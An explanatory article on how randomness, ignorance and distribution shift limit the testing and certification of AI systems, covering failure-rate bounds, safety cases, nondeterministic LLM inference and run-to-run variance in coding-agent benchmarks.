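# How randomness and uncertainty limit the prediction and certification of AI behaviour

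## Chance, ignorance and changed conditions

Developers and regulators of AI systems try to find out how often a system will fail, and how badly, before it goes into wide use. They mostly do this by running the system many times, counting the failures, and inferring from the count what will happen later. This inference can be wrong for several reasons. Many AI systems work partly by chance, so the same input can produce a good result one time and a bad one the next. Nobody fully understands how the larger systems work internally. And users will sooner or later put a system in situations that no tester thought of. Certifying a system means vouching, based on such evidence, that it meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. How reliable the certification is depends on which of these kinds of uncertainty the evidence has addressed.

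In late August 2025, a person who asked Anthropic's language model Claude a question in English could get an answer with a Thai word in the middle. A single answer like this has at least three possible explanations: the software, which picks words partly at random, drew a very unlikely one; the system has a flaw that its makers don't know about; or the question differs from everything they tested. The user cannot tell which is right, and for some weeks Anthropic could not either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the Thai words to a faulty configuration of 25 August, which gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Two other bugs affected Claude in the same weeks. One sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. The other, in a compiler, could make the same prompt succeed on one request and fail on the next. The first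 complaints looked like ordinary variation in user feedback, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the problem.

### How a language model draws its words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, z. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and starts again. The usual conversion gives token i the probability

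exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 91%, 7% and 2%, and at 2 they flatten out to 52%, 28% and 20%. At zero the formula breaks down, and the software simply takes the most probable token every time.

Developers often also limit which tokens can be selected. Anthropic keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, to avoid nonsense. The choice among those tokens is still random, and because each token becomes part of the input for the next one, an unusual choice early on can change the whole answer. A temperature of zero should remove this randomness by always selecting the most probable token, but in practice identical requests can still get different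 answers, which engineers call nondeterminism. In December 2024, Anthropic also discovered a bug in its software for one type of chip that occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero.

### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

Statisticians and engineers have long distinguished chance from ignorance. Aleatory uncertainty (machine-learning papers mostly write "aleatoric") comes from chance in the process itself and remains even when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more evidence could reduce. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that someone has just been handed. After a few tosses, they can't tell whether it is fair or slightly biased. More tosses will settle that, but they won't help anyone predict the next toss of a coin already known to be fair.

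Chance and ignorance both make a chatbot's behaviour uncertain. If it gives dangerous instructions in one out of every 1,000 answers to some prompt, chance determines whether the next answer is dangerous. If nobody has measured that rate, ignorance of it adds to the uncertainty.

Whether an uncertainty counts as chance depends partly on what the observer knows. Anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than by guessing, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, and the uncertainty would then move from aleatory (due to chance) to epistemic (due to ignorance). Sampling a token from a language model is similar. A program normally generates the random numbers, and an engineer who had its starting value and could repeat the computation exactly could predict the token. *Aleatory or epistemic?*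 (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) draws the practical conclusion for engineering that an uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it, with more data or a better model, and aleatory if they see none.

Some safety engineers add ontological uncertainty, in which the model of a situation leaves out something relevant and the modeller does not know it. Gansch and Adee, who write about automated driving for Bosch's research arm, illustrate it in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* with an imaginary universe of two planets. An observer who records the planets' positions can estimate the probability of finding one in a given region. The uncertainty about where it is at a given moment is aleatory. The estimated probabilities are also slightly off because they rest on a finite number of sightings. This uncertainty is epistemic, and more sightings reduce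 it. Then the planets move in a way that contradicts every forecast, because there is a third planet. Sharper estimates for two planets do not help with this, and the observer needs a different model.

By the plain definition, this kind of uncertainty is part of epistemic uncertainty, and Gansch and Adee concede that the border is blurred. They name it separately because reducing it takes different work, mainly monitoring the system in the field after release. They also consider it the main reason driverless cars are hard to validate against rare events.

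Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Unlike the kinds of uncertainty, it is a fact about the world, whether or not anybody has noticed it. It makes earlier knowledge out of date, sometimes quickly. The routing bug at Anthropic at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed traffic across its servers, that share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Even a perfect measurement of the earlier share would have been too low by a factor of twenty within days, although the bug itself had not changed.

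### A 5% risk that grows and a 5% risk that does not

Suppose that experts put the risk of a catastrophic failure in an AI system's first month at 5%, and that the operator plans to run it for 60 months. One reading of the figure is that each month carries an independent 5% risk of failure. The chance of getting through all 60 months is then 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 95%.

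On another reading, the experts mean there is a 5% chance that the system has a fatal flaw. In the extreme version of this reading, the flaw would certainly cause a failure in the first month, and nothing else could ever cause one. The total risk of failure is therefore 5% whether the system runs for 60 months or 600, and it drops to zero if the first month passes without a failure.

Real cases tend to lie in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the flaw exists and, if it does, a 10% chance that it appears in any given month. The risk over five years is then just under 5%, and after twelve months without an appearance, the probability that the flaw exists falls to about 1.5%. Under the fresh-draw reading, with the 5% known for certain, those twelve months would not change the estimate.

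Risk accumulates over repeated uses when the failures are independent, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. If a system with no randomness fails on a fixed 1% of questions, a user who doesn't know which ones has a 63% chance of hitting at least one of them over 100 unrelated questions. The user's ignorance compounds because each question is a separate opportunity for failure. Ignorance about something that all the uses share, such as a common flaw, does not compound in this way. A hundred copies of the system either all have the flaw or all lack it, so they can fail together in a common-cause failure.

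### Two formulas

The arithmetic generalises. If each use of a system fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the uses are independent, n successes in a row have the probability (1 − p)^n, so the risk of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

As long as np is small, this is close to np. For a failure rate of one in a million it grows as follows.

| Number of uses | Risk of at least one failure |
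| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

At a failure rate of one in a million, a million uses produce one failure on average. Some runs of a million will have two or three failures and others none, so the chance of at least one is 63% rather than 100%. The average is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this product to estimate failures in deployment from test results, as a first approximation that assumes independent requests and fixed conditions. The estimate depends a good deal on what counts as a failure. The paper compares a strict count of harmful answers only with broader counts that first add every answer in which the model failed to refuse, and then gibberish.

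The second formula runs the other way, from a clean test to a limit on p. Suppose n independent trials produced no failure. A system with failure rate p does that with probability (1 − p)^n. Set this equal to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where the statistician James Hanley published it in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who treat a series of operations without complications as proof that a technique is safe. After 300 operations without a death, the 95% upper bound on the death rate is about 1%. A confidence bound is a limit on an unknown rate, calculated by a method that is right in a stated share of cases. If the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. This does not mean that the rate has a 95%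 probability of being below the bound.

A probability of that sort requires a prior, a statement of what was plausible before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using one in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, and warn that supposedly neutral priors can disagree. After n clean trials, for example, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit near 3/n, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1.9/n. They also object to using the upper bound as the estimate, because caution at that step can lead to worse decisions later. A hospital that assumes a 1% death rate for every new technique may end up avoiding a better one. For a regulator with little trustworthy prior knowledge of a new AI system, the plain bound still seems the more defensible place to start.

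Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. To keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer. AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful prompts, is more than large enough for that, and a clean result on it bounds the harm rate at about 0.57%. A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer harms. If one model does harm once in 1,000 prompts and another does so half as often, both will probably pass all 520, and a pass lowers the odds that the tested model is the worse one by less than a quarter. With 100,000 prompts, Kaur calculates, a clean result cannot halve those odds once the worse model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes three million clean trials.

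Both formulas assume that the trials are independent and that neither the system nor the conditions change. Any of these assumptions can easily fail. If a tester's 520 prompts are 52 ideas in ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the outcome, there are only 52 independent trials and the bound is 5.6%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied this problem for the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may still be very likely to get through a long test without failing. They propose including the doubt about independence in the calculation and accepting a weaker bound.

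Treating a record without failures as evidence of safety also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who read "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

### The dispute over the distinction

Machine-learning researchers have tried to turn the two words into two numbers that a system could report with each prediction. The most common recipe uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability that is one bit for a fair toss and zero for a certain outcome. It splits the total for an outcome Y into two terms:

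H(Y) = H(Y | θ) + I(Y; θ).

Here θ stands for the unknown probabilities behind the outcome. The term H(Y | θ) represents the aleatory part, the unpredictability that would remain, on average, if θ were known. The mutual information I(Y; θ) represents the epistemic part, the amount by which learning θ would reduce the unpredictability.

If a coin lands either always heads or always tails, and nothing shows which, the next toss has one full bit of uncertainty. Knowing which coin it is would remove all of it, so the epistemic part is 1.00, the highest value possible. For a coin whose bias could be anything, the usual picture of complete ignorance, the recipe gives an epistemic part of only 0.28 and an aleatory part of 0.72. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider this the wrong way round, because a person who has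 ruled out every bias except two surely knows more than a person who has ruled out none. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

Other definitions of epistemic uncertainty give different answers. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, note that the two-faced case has almost no epistemic uncertainty if the term means the number of explanations not yet ruled out. If it means distance from the training data, the answer depends on how much data lies nearby, which the case doesn't specify.

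Both calculations are correct. Mutual information measures how much there is to learn from finding out which coin it is, which takes only a single toss, while the count of hypotheses measures how far the search has already come. The system with the 5% chance of a fatal flaw is equivalent to this coin with the odds at 5 to 95. Predicting its first month involves 0.29 bits of uncertainty, all of it epistemic by the entropy recipe. The system that draws afresh every month has the same 0.29 bits for its first month, but all of it is aleatory. So the recipe does separate the two cases, a difference that matters a great deal over 60 months, provided that somebody can first write down the right hypotheses.

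In practice, aleatory and epistemic estimates are much less distinct. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 post that makes the same case as Kirchhof's paper, reports tests by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve estimation methods. The two estimates ranked inputs almost identically, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. The aleatory estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting inputs from outside the training data, which epistemic estimates are meant to do. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that for entropy-based methods, the aleatory estimates were even better than the epistemic ones at this.

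Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Two methods of measuring uncertainty correctly reported an increase, but one attributed nearly all of it to epistemic uncertainty, while the other divided it between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A low "epistemic" reading is therefore poor evidence that a system's input resembles its training data.

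Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the idea that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. Young's counterexample has two situations, A and B, and a hidden bit that decides the outcome in B. All the training data come from A, where outcomes are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. A million observations in A leave one full bit of uncertainty about B, and a single observation in B removes it. Some ignorance can therefore be reduced only with data from different conditions. If a small fraction η of the data does come from B, the number of observations needed grows in proportion to 1/η. When only one test in 10,000 involves the new conditions, a few hundred tests reveal practically nothing about them. This may be the most useful result in the dispute for safety testing, because it shows that under distribution shift a large test can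 be as uninformative as a small one.

The critics are willing to keep the words. ICLR Blogposts suggests using them as rough labels and then stating exactly what one means and what an estimate is for. It recommends asking where an uncertainty comes from, and cites Baan and colleagues' list of eleven sources in language processing that do not fit the two classes. It also recommends choosing an estimator for the task, since the best one for detecting wrong answers may not be the best for deciding when to give no answer. Kirchhof and colleagues add a kind of uncertainty peculiar to chatbots. Someone who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out may not have said in which country. That uncertainty is irreducible if the chatbot has to answer at once and reducible if it can ask.

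*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) measures uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, given their present beliefs. If the loss is squared error, this measure is the variance; if the loss is logarithmic, it is entropy. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower the expected loss. A developer deciding whether to release a model can therefore ask whether another month of tests would change the decision, and how much that would be worth. But the approach needs a loss function, and people who disagree about the severity of a catastrophe will not agree on one.

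### Safety cases

A test count can justify releasing a system only as part of an argument. The formal version, a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) breaks the definition into four parts: argument, evidence, objective and scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so running the best available tests or meeting a design standard does not count as one. The scope sets out the conditions under which the argument holds.

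About 3,000 independent trials without a harmful answer would support, at 95% confidence, a developer's claim that a chatbot gives a harmful answer to fewer than one in 1,000 requests. The safety case must then justify the assumptions behind that figure, namely that the test prompts resemble real requests, that the graders recognise harm, and that the model being sold is the one that was tested. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, treats such assumptions as claims that need their own justification. In a safety case for a pedestrian detector, for example, someone has to show that the developers agree on what a pedestrian is and where one might appear. Burton expects some gap between estimated and actual risk in any non-trivial system, and calls for conservative methods or safeguards elsewhere in the system to compensate.

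A certificate depends on all of these links, and each needs different evidence. More trials narrow the bound on a failure rate but do little to reduce uncertainty about conditions the trials never covered. For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and look for another type of evidence. Gansch and Adee argue that the safety case for a driverless car should also show how its makers have dealt with ontological uncertainty, which sample size does not measure.

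Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far, which is that most begin when the model is finished. These cases argue that the model is safe to deploy because its developers have looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. In older industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The case for an aircraft engine, for example, rests mainly on the decisions engineers made while developing it, although they also test it against bird strikes.

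## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a language model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model was Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, whose weights anyone can download. The company cut each answer off at 1,000 tokens and set the temperature to zero. This removes random sampling, so all the answers should have been the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers, the most common of which came up only 78 times.

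All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, ending in "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must include at least 72 versions, which diverged from one another later.

### How other people's requests change an answer

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that works out 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ from left to right first gets a number with 22 digits. A standard format keeps about 16 of them, so the 0.1 disappears, and subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking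 Machines Lab took eight numbers that sum to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

A model needs an enormous number of additions to score the candidates for a single token. The programs that do this on a graphics chip, called kernels, divide the work among the chip's cores. When the server is handling many requests at once, each core can compute whole sums. With only a few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits long sums across several cores and then adds the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions, which can change the last digits of the result.

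Servers group incoming requests into batches because this lets them produce far more text per second, and the size of each batch depends on how much traffic other users create. Nothing from those users' prompts leaks into the answer, but the same prompt can go through slightly different arithmetic when the batch size changes.

Small differences in the computed probabilities usually don't change which token is most probable, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two runs of one model chose different next words. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compares 32,640 token choices a small model made when it processed each text alone with those it made when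 it processed texts in a batch of 32. Only 62 choices changed, all among the 4% where the top two tokens' scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the same text alone a second time changed none.

A single different token can change the rest of an answer. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 prompts one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two answers to a prompt typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they hardly ever realigned.

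Although flips are rare, the chance of at least one grows with the length of the answer, following the same formula as the risk of at least one failure in many uses. In a test on school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 flips over 256 answers, or 0.77 per answer. If flips occur independently, about 54% of the answers should contain at least one. In the test, 53.8% of the answers changed.

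Many engineers have instead blamed a race between the cores of a graphics chip, but the computation that turns a prompt into token scores normally doesn't include the operation that causes such races. That operation, the atomic add, lets cores working in parallel add their results to the same total as they finish, which happens in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a version of the race explanation from a preprint, in words that also appear in Yuan and colleagues' paper. As a check, the company multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, and the results were identical to the last bit. Yuan and colleagues' own results can also be explained without a race, since they varied the batch size and the hardware, and both can change the order of the additions.

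The server is therefore deterministic, in that it returns exactly the same answers to exactly the same set of requests. A user sees only one of those requests, so to them the variation is effectively random. Under the engineering rule that an uncertainty is epistemic if someone sees a way to reduce it, this one is epistemic for the company that runs the server and aleatory for its customers.

The variation also has patterns that well-mixed random noise would lack. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found exactly the same statistics for flips and rounding differences in batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernel added numbers in the same order each time. With texts of 512 tokens they found no differences at any batch size they tried, but with 384 tokens more than half of the token choices had slightly different scores in batches of 8 or 16. A tester who used only 512-token texts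 would have reported a perfectly repeatable system. The 992-to-8 split over Feynman's birthplace comes from one server under one pattern of load, and there is little reason to expect the same proportions on another.

### Benchmark scores and refusals

The same mechanism that harmlessly changes the wording of a birthplace can also change whether an answer is right. Models that reason at length before answering are especially prone to this, because longer outputs have more tokens at which to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on maths and programming tests. They used 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of graphics chip, two or four chips, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

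The effect was largest for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME'24 competition problems, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, the standard deviation was 1.71 points. The reasoning model's answers to the same question also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

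AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The small test exaggerates the problem, but developers compare models on small tests, often from a single run, so a lead of a few points on AIME'24 could come from the choice of chip.

These figures are for bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three decimal digits. With 32-bit numbers, the reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 did not vary, and on MATH500 the standard deviation was 0.12 points. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found the same pattern in single tokens. Of 32,640 token choices, 320 flipped in bfloat16, 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in 32-bit. Yuan and colleagues recommend that evaluators either sample several answers at a higher temperature and report the average with error bars, or use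 32-bit arithmetic if they want to rely on a single run at temperature zero. To save memory, their software stores the model in 16 bits and converts it to 32 for the calculations.

Refusals are a more direct concern for safety, because a developer may see a model refuse a harmful prompt tested by itself, then serve the model in batches, where it might not refuse. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batching changed refusals in three small models. Automatic grading at first suggested that verdicts changed in 0.51% of cases for safety prompts and 0.14% for ordinary questions. But a reviewer read 63 apparent flips and found that only 17 were real. Most of the others were grading errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. Correcting for these lowered the estimated rate for safety prompts to about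 0.16%.

A follow-up with 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to be more fragile. The flip rate ranged from zero to 2.39% depending on the model, with 159 flips from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. On the whole, these results are reassuring about batching as a hazard, but less so for anyone relying on a test that found no harmful answers. At a flip rate of 0.16%, about one verdict in a set of 520 harmful prompts would change with the batch. If that verdict changed from refusal to harmful answer, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 0.57% to about 0.91%. Kadadekar therefore recommends testing refusals on the same serving set-up that customers will use.

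### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixes this by making the kernels batch-invariant, so that they add up the numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest part is attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. A standard kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to keep the chip busy at that moment. The batch-invariant kernel uses a fixed piece size of 256 however busy the chip is, which gives three full pieces and one of 232. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

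Making the output deterministic slows generation. On a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42. The company had not put much effort into optimising the deterministic version.

Both vLLM and its competitor SGLang have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on jobs that didn't need live responses. It can also slow down requests that don't need determinism. With 11 ordinary requests, the server produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

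The LLM-42 system relies on flips being rare. It generates text with the fast kernels, then checks the tokens in groups of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token fails the check, the system discards it and everything after it, inserts the token from the check and continues. It checks only requests marked as deterministic. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. When every request had to be deterministic, it recomputed about 11% of the tokens on the worst workload.

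*CoRun* (2026) instead pads every batch to a fixed shape, so that ordinary fast kernels always add in the same order. It reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels on three large models. The method works best when many requests arrive at once and all of them need deterministic answers. The slowdown of 2025 was therefore largely an engineering problem, although some of it remains.

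Other parts of the serving process vary besides batch size. Servers split long prompts into chunks, and they store intermediate results for openings that many prompts share, such as a company's standing instructions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested requests one at a time, so the batch could not vary, and still found that answers could depend on whether the server had stored the beginning of the prompt. It also cites a study in which benchmark scores changed by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

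Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, responded by defining determinism for the whole server. For a fixed model and installation, two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random draws must get bit-for-bit identical token scores at every position that both reach. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. With Llama3.1-8B, the modes passed almost everywhere, apart from one SGLang configuration. With Gemma3-4B, every configuration failed in every category. When vLLM processed the same prompt in chunks of different sizes, for example, none of 90 comparisons matched. Buyers therefore can't assume that a "deterministic" setting guarantees identical scores, although a mismatch changes the text only at a near-tie, so these failures don't mean that users often saw different words.

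Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a server that fixes its kernel settings once for each model and machine and never adapts them to the load. They also wrote a computer-checked proof, about 65,000 lines long for 14,000 lines of server code, that batching, chunking and stored results cannot change the scores. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work correctly, and it covers one installation at a time. New hardware, a new compiler version or a different number format can change the answers again, so a certificate that relied on the proof would have to name the hardware, compiler version and number format.

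All of these methods change the server. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried changing the model instead, so that it would have fewer near-ties to begin with. During fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected examples, they added a penalty to the usual loss:

λ · max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)).

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the scores of the two leading tokens, m is the smallest gap between them that incurs no penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight. The value of m is twice a near-worst rounding difference, because rounding could lower the top token's score and raise the runner-up's by that amount at the same time.

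The share of answers that changed with the batch was 38.1%, down from 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy on the maths problems also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%, and the benefit did not carry over to programming tasks. The remaining flips occurred at gaps as large as before. Training can make near-ties rarer but cannot rule them out, and it does not change the hardware's rounding, so it cannot replace a deterministic server for anyone who needs a guarantee. The training was also limited to models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters, so the effect on a large model is unknown.

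### What a repeatable answer is worth

The clearest benefit of determinism is that it makes faults easier to find. An intermittent fault like Anthropic's compiler bug is hard to recognise on a server whose answers vary even when it is working properly. On a deterministic server at temperature zero, two different answers to the same request prove there is a fault. Engineers can also replay a failure until they understand it, and check after an update whether any of thousands of stored answers has changed. An auditor can ask a developer to reproduce a harmful answer from the logs.

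Determinism also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. If the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them round numbers differently, training uses slightly wrong probabilities. In one Thinking Machines Lab experiment, this made the model's reward collapse partway through training. Making the two programs' arithmetic bit-identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction.

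On a deterministic server, 1,000 clean answers to the same prompt count as only one trial when estimating a failure rate. With one clean trial, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95%. To learn more, a tester has to change the prompt or the random draws.

A repeatable answer is not necessarily a good one. Qin and colleagues give the extreme example of a server that scores every token as zero and always returns the same token, which would satisfy their definition. More realistically, a chatbot that gets the dose of a medicine wrong would give the same wrong dose to everyone who asked in the same words. Determinism also covers only identical prompts, so it does not guarantee a similar answer if a user adds a comma.

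Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, go further and argue that making deterministic inference the norm does harm. They see a language model as a probability distribution over answers, of which greedy decoding (taking the most probable token each time) shows only one. Suppose the greedy answer to a prompt is a refusal, but a sampled answer is harmful 1% of the time. A test at temperature zero would miss this risk. If the product samples its answers and a user generates 16 of them, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 15%. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism also helps attackers, since an attack that works once will work every time.

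They make a similar argument about ability. They reworded questions from four standard language tests without changing the correct answers, and report that the rewording hurt greedy answers more than it hurt a majority vote over ten sampled answers. Some of that advantage probably comes from the voting, so the comparison is not quite fair to determinism. The paper's numbers are also weak evidence in general, because it describes the values in two of its main tables, including the one on harmful answers, as simulated.

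The argument about the refusal is simple arithmetic and doesn't depend on those tables. It shows that the test and the product must choose their tokens in the same way. If the product also runs at temperature zero on a deterministic server, that exact prompt never produces the harmful 1%, and the test result is right. A small change in wording may still bring it out. If the product samples its tokens, the test at temperature zero has measured a different system.

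Joshi and colleagues accept deterministic modes for debugging, regression tests and exact reinforcement learning, but object to treating bit-for-bit identical output as the general goal. They distinguish it from two weaker kinds of stability. In one, the distribution of answers stays the same from one day or machine to the next. In the other, only the meaning of the answers does. A claim that a chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 requests needs the distribution to stay the same, but doesn't need any single answer to repeat.

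Treating sampling and arithmetic as separate questions resolves much of the dispute. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that even a sampled answer is exactly repeatable if the model, prompt, arithmetic and seed (the starting value for the random numbers) are all fixed. A tester can therefore draw 1,000 answers at the temperature the product uses, each with its own seed, and replay any harmful one later. SGLang already has a sampler that works this way, and LLM-42 lets the user decide for each request whether the answer must be repeatable. Sampling with known seeds seems the right arrangement for safety testing, because testers can still find rare answers and then reproduce them to investigate.

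But Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed does not stop a web page or a database from changing between two runs. This matters for AI agents, where one different token can lead to a different action. On a commercial service, setting a seed usually doesn't keep the batch or the kernels the same either.

Some commercial models no longer let customers set the temperature. According to the developer documentation in Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on return an error when a program sends one. Gemini ignores the setting without returning an error, and so does DeepSeek when it is reasoning. An outside tester cannot repeat the Feynman experiment on such models, and exact replay is possible only if the provider offers it. Ignoring the setting is worse for evaluation than returning an error, because a tester can unknowingly publish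 results as "temperature zero" when the model was sampling.

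## Coding agents given the same task ten times

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a search or a file edit, a program called a scaffold runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's input for the next command. Developers usually measure an agent by running it once on each task in a fixed set and reporting the share it solved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran every task ten times in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* to check how much that share depends on luck.

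The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people reported in real software projects on GitHub. The agent has to change the code to fix the problem, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the setting its developers recommend. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

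Each configuration was run ten times without changes, and its best and worst rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, for example, averaged 23.9% but scored as low as 21.4% and as high as 26.4%. A developer who ran the benchmark once could have published either extreme. The standard deviation between rounds ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across configurations. These models solved between a sixth and two thirds of the tasks, and a stronger agent's score has less room to vary. At a 95% success rate, the standard deviation of an agent's score over 500 independent tasks cannot exceed about one point.

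Setting the temperature to zero left the standard deviation unchanged for two of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and raised it for the other four. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

### How identical runs come apart

At temperature zero, the variation starts with the kind of rounding differences that produced 80 answers about Richard Feynman, and the agent's software environment can add to it. Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were tokens 9 and 32. Temperature zero therefore delayed the first difference by a sentence or two, in runs that averaged about 31 commands.

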